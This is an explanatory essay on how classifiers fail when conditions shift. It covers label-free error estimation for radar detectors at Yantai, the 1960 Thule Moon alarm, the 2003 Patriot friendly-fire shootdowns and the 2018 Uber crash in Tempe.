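A ship-detection radar receives echoes from both ships and waves, and the waves change by the hour. Out-of-distribution (OOD) scores can flag individual echoes as unfamiliar, but they don't measure how often the detector is wrong. To decide whether to keep using the detector, an operator needs an estimate of its error rate in the current sea conditions, usually without knowing the correct label of any new echo.

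### Clutter or target

A maritime radar divides the distance in front of it into short steps called range cells and decides for each cell whether it contains a target. If c is the clutter, n the receiver's noise and s the echo of a target, the signal from a cell is

x = c + n without a target, or x = s + c + n with one.

The simplest detector reports a target when the power of the echo exceeds a threshold T. A fixed threshold would cause a flood of false alarms as soon as the wind rose, so many radars use constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection, which sets the threshold separately for each cell. The detector measures the average power μ in the neighbouring cells and combines it with a statistical model of the clutter. In the simplest model, clutter power has an exponential distribution, and the probability that clutter alone exceeds the threshold is

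P(false alarm) = exp(−T/μ).

For one false alarm in 10,000 cells, the threshold T must be 9.2 times the mean clutter power μ. If the detector can estimate μ from only 16 neighbouring cells, the factor rises to 12.5 to allow for errors in the estimate. When rougher water doubles the clutter power, the threshold also doubles and the false-alarm rate stays the same, but the radar misses weak targets it would have found in a calmer sea.

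CFAR detection corrects for changes in the average level of clutter but not in the shape of its distribution. Breaking waves can change that shape by returning short, strong spikes. Suppose the average power μ stays the same, but the probability of exceeding the threshold T becomes exp(−√(2T/μ)), which makes very strong echoes more common. If T stays at 9.2 times the average, false alarms rise from 1 to 137 per 10,000 cells. Engineers have better models of sea clutter, but Zang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that real clutter often fits no model chosen in advance.

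A neural network can learn more complicated differences between clutter and targets from labelled echoes. The network that Zang and colleagues tested takes 64 successive pulses from a range cell and computes a probability for clutter and for each type of target. But it learns what waves look like from the seas in its training data, so in a different sea it may mistake waves for targets or miss targets that no longer stand out in the same way.

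Labels for the new echoes usually arrive too late to reveal this, because someone has to check the echoes by hand, compare them with other sensors or reconstruct afterwards what was there. Developers could update the network continually, using its own answers as labels, but its errors would then enter the training data and could accumulate. Zang and colleagues therefore recommend updating only after a substantial loss of performance, which requires estimating performance without labels.

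### Average and thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate takes the network's confidence at face value. If the network is 90% confident on average, the estimated error is 10%. For n echoes,

estimated error = (1/n) Σ [1 − max p_k(x_i)],

where p_k(x_i) is the probability of class k for echo i. This average-confidence estimate is right if the network is calibrated, meaning that its answers at 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Developers can improve the calibration by dividing the logits by a temperature chosen on held-out data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, found that this reduced the estimate's average error from 18.1 to 6.0 percentage points on newly collected or redrawn versions of ImageNet. But a temperature that suits one sea may not suit the next.

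Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses confidence values only to rank inputs. The developer measures the error rate on labelled validation data from the training conditions, then sets a confidence threshold so that the same share of validation inputs falls below it. The estimated error in deployment is the share of new inputs below that threshold. Suppose the network misclassifies 4% of validation echoes, and 4% of all validation echoes have confidence below 70%. The threshold is then 70%, and if 15% of echoes in a new sea fall below it, the estimated error is 15%. The estimate is correct if the number of echoes below the threshold equals the number misclassified, even if they are not the same echoes.

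Garg and colleagues proved, for a simple case, that this balance can hold when a shortcut's reliability changes. Their inputs have two features, one that always reveals the class and a shortcut that matches the class only some of the time. A classifier that adds the two makes errors only when the shortcut indicates the wrong class. It misclassifies a fixed share of those inputs, and an equal share fall below the confidence threshold. If the shortcut is wrong twice as often, the overall error rate and the share of all inputs below the threshold both double, so the estimate remains correct. However, the estimate can be too low if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in deployment than in training.

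Both estimates depend on the network becoming less confident when it makes more errors. If it confidently mistakes ships for waves, neither estimate will reflect those errors.

### Matching outputs to the training proportions

Zang and colleagues also use the proportion of each class in the training data. Their method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), assumes that these proportions still hold and measures how far the network's outputs deviate from them.

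The program takes as many labels as there are new echoes, in the training proportions, and pairs each echo with one label. Pairing echo i with label y costs

1 − p_y(x_i),

which is the probability the network gave to all the other classes. The program chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost, and the average cost per echo is the estimated error. With only two classes, the best pairing is easy to find. The program ranks the echoes by their probability of being a ship and gives the available "ship" labels to those at the top.

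For example, suppose that 50 of 100 echoes come from ships, the same proportion as in training. The detector calls 90 of them clutter and 10 ships, each with 99% confidence. Average confidence implies an error of 1%. Thresholded confidence gives 0% if the threshold is below 99%. POT has 50 "ship" labels to distribute. Ten go to echoes that the detector also called ships, at a cost of 0.01 each, and the other 40 have to go to echoes that it called clutter, at 0.99 each. The remaining 50 echoes receive "clutter" labels at 0.01 each, so the estimate is

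(60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.99)/100 = 0.402, or 40.2%.

A detector that reports only 10 ships must miss at least 40 of the 50, so its true error is at least 40%. The error is 40% if all 10 reported ships are real, and 60% if all 10 are false alarms.

The average-confidence estimate is the cost of pairing every echo with the detector's own answer, which is always the label with the lowest cost, so the POT estimate can never be lower. The POT estimate is also at least half the difference between the detector's class proportions and the training proportions, because any label other than the detector's answer has a cost of at least 0.5. In the example this difference is 40 points, so the POT estimate would have been at least 20% however confident the detector was.

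A thresholded version, TPOT, counts the costs that reach a threshold instead of averaging all of them, so a few extreme values can't distort the result. It sets the threshold on validation data so that the share of costs reaching it matches the known error rate. The estimated error rate for a new sea is the share of costs that reach the same threshold.

Lu, Qin and colleagues had already published both calculations, with the same lower bounds but under other names, in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023). The radar paper cites their work on another point but presents POT and TPOT as its own proposals. Its main contribution is the test on radar data.

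The method misses errors that cancel out. If the detector classified 25 of the ships as clutter and 25 patches of clutter as ships, it would still report 50 of each. At 99% confidence, POT would estimate an error of 1%, although half the classifications were wrong. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data may not reveal errors that preserve the class proportions.

### Sixty-six hours off Yantai

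Zang and colleagues tested the estimates on recordings that China's Naval Aviation University made at Yantai, on the coast of Shandong, between 12 and 15 November 2022. The university used an X-band radar, which has a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, to make 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each, roughly one per hour. The sea state ranged from 2 (waves under half a metre on the usual scale) to 5 (waves of 2.5 to 4 metres). The real targets were passing cargo ships and two steel buoys. The researchers also added the echoes of a simulated target, which made four types of target in all.

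They chose two recordings from each of the four sea states and trained a separate detector on part of each recording. They tested each of the eight detectors on the other 70 recordings, which gave 560 pairs of estimated and true error rates.

They used a balanced average so that many easy cases would not hide a few badly degraded ones. They grouped the cases by true error rate, averaged the estimation error within each group, and then averaged the groups with equal weight. Suppose one group has eight easy recordings with estimates off by 3 points, and another has two difficult recordings with estimates off by 50. The ordinary average is 12.4 points, but the balanced average is 26.5. The table gives balanced averages in percentage points. The two-class task is to tell clutter from targets, and the five-class task also distinguishes the four types of target.

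| Classes | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 29.48 | 4.67 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 30.42 | 7.94 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.82 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

The confidence-based estimates were least accurate when the detectors made the most errors, and were usually far too low in those cases. Average confidence also became less accurate as the detector's class proportions moved further from the true ones. Weighting the validation errors by how often each level of confidence occurred in the new recording helped very little, with a balanced average of 31.97 points for two classes.

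The radar paper doesn't describe any temperature adjustment, so poor calibration may account for some of average confidence's large error. The temperature can't explain the result for thresholded confidence in the two-class task, because changing it doesn't change how the echoes rank by confidence. The detectors must often have been wrong with high confidence. POT's success suggests that they also tended to err in one direction in any given sea, because errors in both directions would have partly cancelled out.

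Thresholded confidence was much more accurate on photographs. In tests by Lu and colleagues on artificially distorted ImageNet images, its estimates were off by 3.4 points when it ranked inputs by entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. Average confidence was off by 10.3 points, and the method that the radar paper calls TPOT by 1.4. These are ordinary averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the radar figures. All the methods were less accurate when the test images showed new varieties of the known classes. On one set of 26 classes, thresholded confidence was off by 16.6 points, POT by 17.8 and TPOT by 10.5.

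Each detector in the Yantai experiment was trained on 40% of a single recording, equivalent to 26 seconds of radar data, so it probably degraded more than a detector trained on months of varied weather would. But the radar, the site and the two buoys stayed the same throughout, which made the test easier. The 560 cases also share only 71 recordings, so they are far from independent.

### When the number of ships changes

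POT and TPOT depend on the class proportions staying the same, which Zang and colleagues assumed but didn't test. This was probably close to true at Yantai, where the buoys were always present, but in a shipping lane the number of targets changes with the traffic.

Suppose that in the earlier example only 10 of the 100 echoes came from ships and the detector classified all 100 correctly. Its outputs would be the same as before, with 10 ships and 90 patches of clutter at 99% confidence. POT would again estimate an error of 40.2%, but the true error would be zero.

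The change is even larger in the earlier example of icebergs and ships, where icebergs fall from 60% of the targets in 2019 to 0.1% in 2021. The classifier would have labelled about 5% of the 2021 targets as icebergs. If each label had 95% confidence, POT would have used the 2019 proportions to estimate an error of about 55%, but the actual error was 5%.

Lu and colleagues tested milder changes of this kind by drawing new class proportions at random. Each class normally makes up 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, and the new shares typically differed from that by about 4 percentage points. On distorted images, the average error of TPOT's estimates rose from 1.7 to 4.0 points, and that of POT's from 2.2 to 2.8. But on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 photographs, both methods' estimates became more accurate, probably because they had been too low before and a mismatch in the proportions raises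 them.

A natural change in proportions also caused trouble in a test on recognising toxic online comments. TPOT was off by 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for average confidence, and Lu and colleagues attribute its overestimate to the changed proportions. POT without the threshold was off by 1.2 points. These results support using the method when proportions vary slightly, but they don't cover changes as large as those in ship traffic or iceberg counts.

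The training proportions may also have been unrealistic. Developers often train on equal numbers of target and clutter cells, although at sea perhaps one cell in 1,000 contains a target. If POT used the training proportions as its reference, it would estimate an error of about 50% for a perfect detector. A user could enter the real proportions instead, but missing every ship would raise the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, too little for any of these methods to measure.

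### Why no estimator works for every shift

A better calculation can't remove the need for an assumption, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with several error rates. To see this, consider a detector that calls every strong echo a ship and every weak one clutter. Its training data contain 50 ships, of which 40 return strong echoes, and 50 patches of clutter, of which 5 do. It therefore gets 15 of 100 wrong. In a new sea, 24 of 100 echoes are strong. The error rate depends on what has stayed the same:

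| What stayed the same since training | Ships among the 100 echoes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The share of ships, and of clutter patches, that return strong echoes | 20 | 12% |
| The probability that a strong echo is a ship, and that a weak one is | 35 | 16.5% |
| The proportion of ships | 50 | at least 26% |

The first row describes label shift. If 20 ships are present, 16 of them and 8 of the 80 clutter patches return strong echoes, which gives the observed 24. The detector misses the other 4 ships and raises 8 false alarms. The second row describes covariate shift, and the third is POT's assumption. The 24 strong and 76 weak echoes don't show which row is correct, and adding any number of unlabelled echoes in the same ratio wouldn't help.

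Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Even if we know the full training distribution and the exact distribution of the new inputs, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y|x) in deployment. If we knew P(y|x), we could also write down the best classifier for the new conditions. Estimating an arbitrary classifier's error is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier, and a method that is right under one kind of shift must be wrong under some others.

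An estimator can still be useful where its assumption is plausible. If a radar watches the same stretch of water, the number of targets may well change less within an hour than the waves do. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), an early paper on the method that Lu and colleagues later developed, found that batches of 2,000 inputs were enough for good estimates on artificially altered images. One recording of a single range cell at Yantai contained 2,048 blocks of 64 pulses, so a radar could collect a batch of that size in about a minute. However, neighbouring blocks are similar, so they carry less information than 2,000 independent inputs.

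### Acting on an estimate

A sudden rise in the POT estimate means that the detector's reports no longer fit the expected proportions, either because the detector has deteriorated or because the traffic has changed. Labeling a few echoes can often show which. In the example with 100 echoes, the uncertain ones are the 40 that the detector called clutter and POT paired with "ship" labels. Most of these come from ships if the detector has failed, but none do if the traffic has thinned. An operator could check ten of them with a camera, or against the positions that large ships broadcast by radio.

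If the detector has failed, its developers can retrain it on labelled echoes from the new sea. Retraining is the most reliable remedy, but it takes time, and the sea may change again before the new version is ready. Training on recordings from many sea states would make the next conditions less likely to differ from the training data.

Adapting the detector with unlabelled echoes is faster but riskier, especially if the method forces the detector's answers to match the training proportions. If 50 of the 100 echoes are ships, this could recover many of the missed ones. If only 10 are, the adapted detector would report 40 ships that don't exist. The POT estimate also assumes the training proportions, so a new estimate after adaptation would look excellent in both cases.

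The operator can also temporarily stop relying on the detector and use a CFAR detector, another sensor or a human lookout. Missed ships and false alarms have different consequences, so the choice depends on which has become more common, which a single error rate doesn't show. The choice also depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. An estimate that is off by 2.17 points on average is precise enough to identify a detector that gets 40% of its answers wrong, but not to show whether the false-alarm rate has risen from 0.01% to 1%. In a radar with 10,000 range cells, that rise means 100 false alarms per scan instead of one.

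## False identifications in missile warning and air defence

Engineers can also write a classifier's rules by hand instead of training it on examples, as they did for an American missile-warning radar in Greenland and the Patriot air-defence system. In October 1960 the radar reported echoes from the Moon as a missile attack. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two allied aircraft as enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three people.

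Hand-written rules have no training distribution, but the nearest equivalent is the range of conditions the engineers had in mind when they wrote and tested them. A rule can fail outside that range just as a trained network can fail outside its training distribution. Broken equipment, poor communications and bad orders can also lead to a false identification, or to weapons being fired because of one, so distribution shift may be only part of the explanation.

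### How the radar at Thule recognised missiles

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the US Air Force planned a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) with sites in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official study for the US Air Defense Command, the first site, near Thule in Greenland, had four fixed antennas, each about 50 metres high and 120 metres wide. Each antenna swept two flat, fan-shaped beams from side to side, at 3.5° and 7° above the horizon. The radar's estimated range was 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres).

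A missile on its way from the Soviet Union to North America would rise through the lower fan and then the upper one. The radar measured its position and speed, and a computer estimated its path from these measurements. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so the computer could forecast the point of impact to within about 300 miles. The results went to NORAD headquarters in Colorado Springs at least 15 minutes before the first missile would land.

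In November 1957, the Air Force required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirements doesn't mention the Moon. To save money, the Air Force dropped a planned third fan and postponed the tracking radars, which would have followed individual objects and reduced false alarms. Construction of Thule's first tracking radar began only in October 1960, the month of the alarm.

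### Echoes from the Moon

On 5 October 1960, less than a week after the site began limited operation, the rising Moon set off an alarm at NORAD. Ray gives its level as five, the highest at the time. The system reported an object in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, mentions echoes in only one fan. In both accounts, the system predicted no impact points and NORAD treated the alarm as false. The study adds that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, also treated it as false.

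The Moon, 384,000 kilometres away, was probably mistaken for a missile because of a known limitation of pulsed radar, though Ray doesn't explain the error. An echo from 4,600 kilometres away returns after 31 milliseconds, while one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar sent a new pulse every 31 milliseconds, it would have sent more than 80 others before the Moon's echo arrived. The receiver would measure the delay from the latest pulse and so place the object within 4,600 kilometres. The remedy fits this explanation. Wainstein and colleagues describe it as improved gating, or filtering out unwanted signals, and Ray says it kept the Moon's echoes out of the computer.

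The timing should also have ruled out a missile. Ray puts the whole flight from the Soviet Union to the United States at 33 to 46 minutes, so no missile would spend 20 minutes between the two fans. The 20-minute figure is doubtful, because the Moon climbs by at most about 3.5° an hour at Thule's latitude and would need about an hour to move from the centre of one fan to the centre of the other. In either case, the Moon's path didn't fit a ballistic arc, which may be why the computer predicted no impact points.

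Popular accounts are more dramatic than the two histories. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes a report of a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and notes that accounts differ on whether the staff were calm or close to panic. The web page *BMEWS* describes thousands of warnings arriving at Cheyenne Mountain, although Ray places NORAD's operations centre at Ent Air Force Base. Neither history's account of the alarm gives a number of missiles or a percentage, but both document the false report, the missing impact points and the decision to treat the alarm as false. Ray also documents the alarm level. If a display did show 99.9%, the figure could only have reflected the possibilities the engineers had built into the rules, much like the confidence of a classifier that has to choose among known classes.

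Vehicles and test equipment near the antennas later caused more false alarms through electrical interference. This appeared in only one fan, and NORAD's staff again took no undue action. Satellites and their fragments were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans, at Thule and at the second site in Alaska. The engineers installed a correction for them in July 1961. Satellites are a clearer example of a changing environment than the Moon, because hardly any were in orbit when the Air Force wrote its requirements. The Moon had always been there, and a month of recordings from the finished radar would probably have revealed the problem it caused.

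### What Patriot expected and what it met

A Patriot battery has a radar, a computer, a control station with two operators, and missile launchers. The computer assigns each radar track a symbol, such as friend, unknown or a type of missile. The "unknown" symbol covers objects the system cannot identify, an option that a classifier with only known classes lacks.

The computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. One of these is the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted system called Mode 4.

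The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. Patriot's task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Much of its operation was automatic, and the army trained operators to trust the software. The Board considered this design necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

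This difference in proportions is a label shift, like the disappearance of the icebergs. Suppose the rules correctly label every missile but also label one in 1,000 aircraft sorties as a missile. In an attack with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 sorties, they would produce 1,000 correct missile labels and one false one. With nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, they would produce nine correct missile labels and 41 false ones, so only 18% of the missile labels would be correct.

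The real error rate must have been far lower, but there were many opportunities for error. Coalition forces deployed about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false identifications. The Board also estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

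Iraq may not have launched any anti-radiation missiles. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a US military spokesperson who identified the weapons Iraq had launched as two types of ballistic missile, unguided rockets and one cruise missile. If that list is complete, every anti-radiation missile that Patriot reported was a false identification, however accurate its rules were.

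The tests before the war concentrated on whether Patriot could hit a target, not whether it could avoid firing on thousands of friendly aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports four operational tests of the newest version of Patriot, in which two of seven new interceptors destroyed their targets and two of three older ones hit drone aircraft. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that any aircraft in the air was therefore almost by definition American or British.

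### The British Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent. The Patriot battery's display showed a missile coming straight towards the crew. The battery sent an IFF signal but received no reply, and the crew fired. The interceptor hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

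The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Of the factors the board listed, this is the closest to a fault in a classifier, because the missile class was defined so broadly that it included an aircraft on an ordinary landing approach.

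The missing reply was a separate failure. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the false classification. Mode 1 could have served as a second means of identification, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The air force had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew unaware of the failure would not have known to use it.

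The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. It had no data connection and could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as friendly, even without an IFF reply. The missing data connection may also have contributed to the lack of Mode 1 codes.

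The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board found that these rules did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

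*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command said a transponder failure had caused the misidentification of the Tornado and the crew had not been negligent. But a transponder failure only removes the evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The Tornado also became a target because a descending aircraft could meet the battery's targeting criteria and the rules allowed the crew to fire at it.

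Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, doubted parts of the British account too. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he pointed out that the type of anti-radiation missile he believed was in the region flies at about Mach 2, while the Tornado was probably flying at Mach 0.8 or less. He asked how any sensible rule could confuse them. He also inferred that the battery had not recorded its data, in which case nobody could verify that it had sent a proper IFF signal. The British board had the aircraft's recorder and found no firm evidence that its IFF had answered any signal during the mission. That supports the theory that the aircraft had a fault, but doesn't prove it, and the published summary doesn't answer Postol's question about speed.

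### The American F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board says that Patriot classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the supposed ballistic missile must have been the F/A-18. The most detailed public account, Riggs's television investigation *Blue On Blue* (2004), relies heavily on unnamed sources, and some of its details are doubtful. For example, it says in one place that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile. Both claims contradict the British summary.

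Riggs had accompanied a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. He saw false missile tracks on its displays, and once an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but according to an internal army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

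On the night of 2 April, Riggs's sources say, the display showed a ballistic missile that several Patriot batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. The battalion's control centre had the same track. An officer there ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, which started an automatic sequence that fired two interceptors. The operators could have displayed the target's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked the speed.

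The system at a second battery, about 100 miles to the south, then changed its label for another F/A-18 from the same flight from "unknown" to "missile". The officers there had orders to launch, but they took time to examine the flight data and didn't fire. The next day the first battery's display showed 15 missiles at once. The crew had permission to shoot but no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

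The technical cause remains uncertain. John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org suggested that separate tracks from many radars had confused the computer. The soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before Kuwait, which would fit a problem that appears only when many batteries operate close together. But Riggs's sources also reported false tracks in later training in Texas, so the conditions in Iraq can't have been the only cause. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, and the Defense Science Board notes that investigators often have too little data to determine exactly what failed in these incidents.

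A rewritten news report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that, according to the official inquiry, two batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated launch procedures. The published summary of the inquiry apparently gave no further detail. If the report is accurate, an important difference between the two shootdowns is that the crew that hit the Tornado had followed its rules.

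### How much distribution shift explains

The Thule alarm is a good example of a new-class input, because the radar detected something other than the missiles, meteors and atmospheric effects its designers had planned for. The lack of a tracking radar probably also made the mistake easier, since tracking the object for a few minutes could have shown that it wasn't moving like a missile.

The Tornado was a familiar kind of object, since friendly aircraft were by far the most common things in the sky and had to descend to land. Distribution shift explains why there were so many false identifications relative to real missiles, and why criteria written for a worldwide threat suited Iraq badly. It doesn't explain the transponder's power failure, the delayed communications equipment or the missing codes. Mode 4's weakness in the war wasn't a surprise either, since the Defense Science Board says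 it had performed poorly in many training exercises.

An out-of-distribution detector might not have saved the Tornado. If it had used the same features as Patriot's rules, its input would have been an object descending towards the battery without an IFF reply, which matched the rules for a missile. Aircraft and missiles overlapped in those features, so the Tornado could look like a familiar missile instead of an unfamiliar aircraft. Separating them better would have required other information, such as a more precise speed or the planned routes of returning aircraft.

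Whether the F/A-18 case is an example of distribution shift depends on what caused the false track. If many overlapping radars produced it, Patriot was operating under conditions that its tests had not covered. If the software made the same error with only a few radars, the cause was an ordinary defect.

A false identification does harm only if it leads to a decision to fire. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, separates three hazards: a friendly aircraft is within range, the system fails to identify it as friendly, and the battery fires. McCarthy argues that the first is unavoidable in a shared battle space, so prevention depends on the other two. On 2 April, the second battery's computer apparently made the same kind of mistake as the first battery's, but its officers did not fire.

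The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up protected corridors for returning aircraft, improving information sharing between air-defence systems, and giving Patriot's operators more control. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even in a future war that matched the designers' assumptions exactly.

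### Time and evidence for checking an alarm

NORAD staff had more time and a clearer sign of an error than the Patriot crews did. The F/A-18 column follows Riggs's account.

| | Thule alarm | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | at least 15 minutes if the attack had been real | about 1 minute | seconds |
| Evidence against a missile | no predicted impact points | a flight path that would soon have changed | speed data that nobody had checked |
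| Other sources of information | no other BMEWS site in operation | a radio link through another battery | other Patriot batteries |
| Response | staff treated the alarm as false | crew fired | an order led to an automatic launch |

The consequences of waiting also differed. The Patriot crews believed that a missile was about to hit their own position, so a wrong decision to wait could have killed them. NORAD did not control a weapon that had to fire within a minute. Strategic Air Command received its warnings through NORAD instead of directly from Thule. Wainstein and colleagues point out that the command could launch its bombers on an uncertain warning and recall them later. It could not recall long-range missiles after launch.

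Giving operators more control helps little if they see only the computer's conclusion. The crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but they had little information with which to question the symbol on the display. In the F/A-18 case, agreement between several batteries looked like confirmation, but batteries that exchange tracks and run the same software can share the same error. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a separate sensor.

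Separate sensors helped commanders during a later false alarm. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes how a faulty computer chip at NORAD inserted false numbers of missiles into its warning messages in June 1980. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, so commanders could call off further action. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that such alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Similarly, the staff at Thule judged their alarm correctly, but one correct judgement is little evidence of how they would have read the same display during a crisis.

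## Road vehicles: an unexpected pedestrian and poor visibility

Driving software often has less time than a Patriot crew to identify what its sensors have detected. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with experimental software that steered, accelerated and braked on routes mapped in advance. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

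The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists each label the software gave the woman and where it predicted she would go.

### Changing labels and lost history

The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane, and used this goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. If that path crossed the car's, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

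Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. The table shows the result in Tempe, where the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane and the woman was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
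|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
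| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 4.2 metres in three seconds but only 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is easy to confuse with measurement error. By the time the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, it had tracked her for three seconds but had discarded the positions that would have shown her crossing. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, it predicted a path along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles there usually travelled that way.

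The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians. The NTSB says in one passage that the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But the rules the NTSB describes connect crosswalks with goals, not labels, so the reason for the wrong labels remains unclear.

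### Braking and supervision

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert at the start of this pause. If braking within these limits could still prevent a collision after the pause, the software braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

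In Tempe the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began, and that braking at once within Uber's limits would have slowed it only to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

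An earlier correct prediction would have helped more. At the first "bicycle" label, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. The situation would not have counted as an emergency, so there would have been no pause.

The Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

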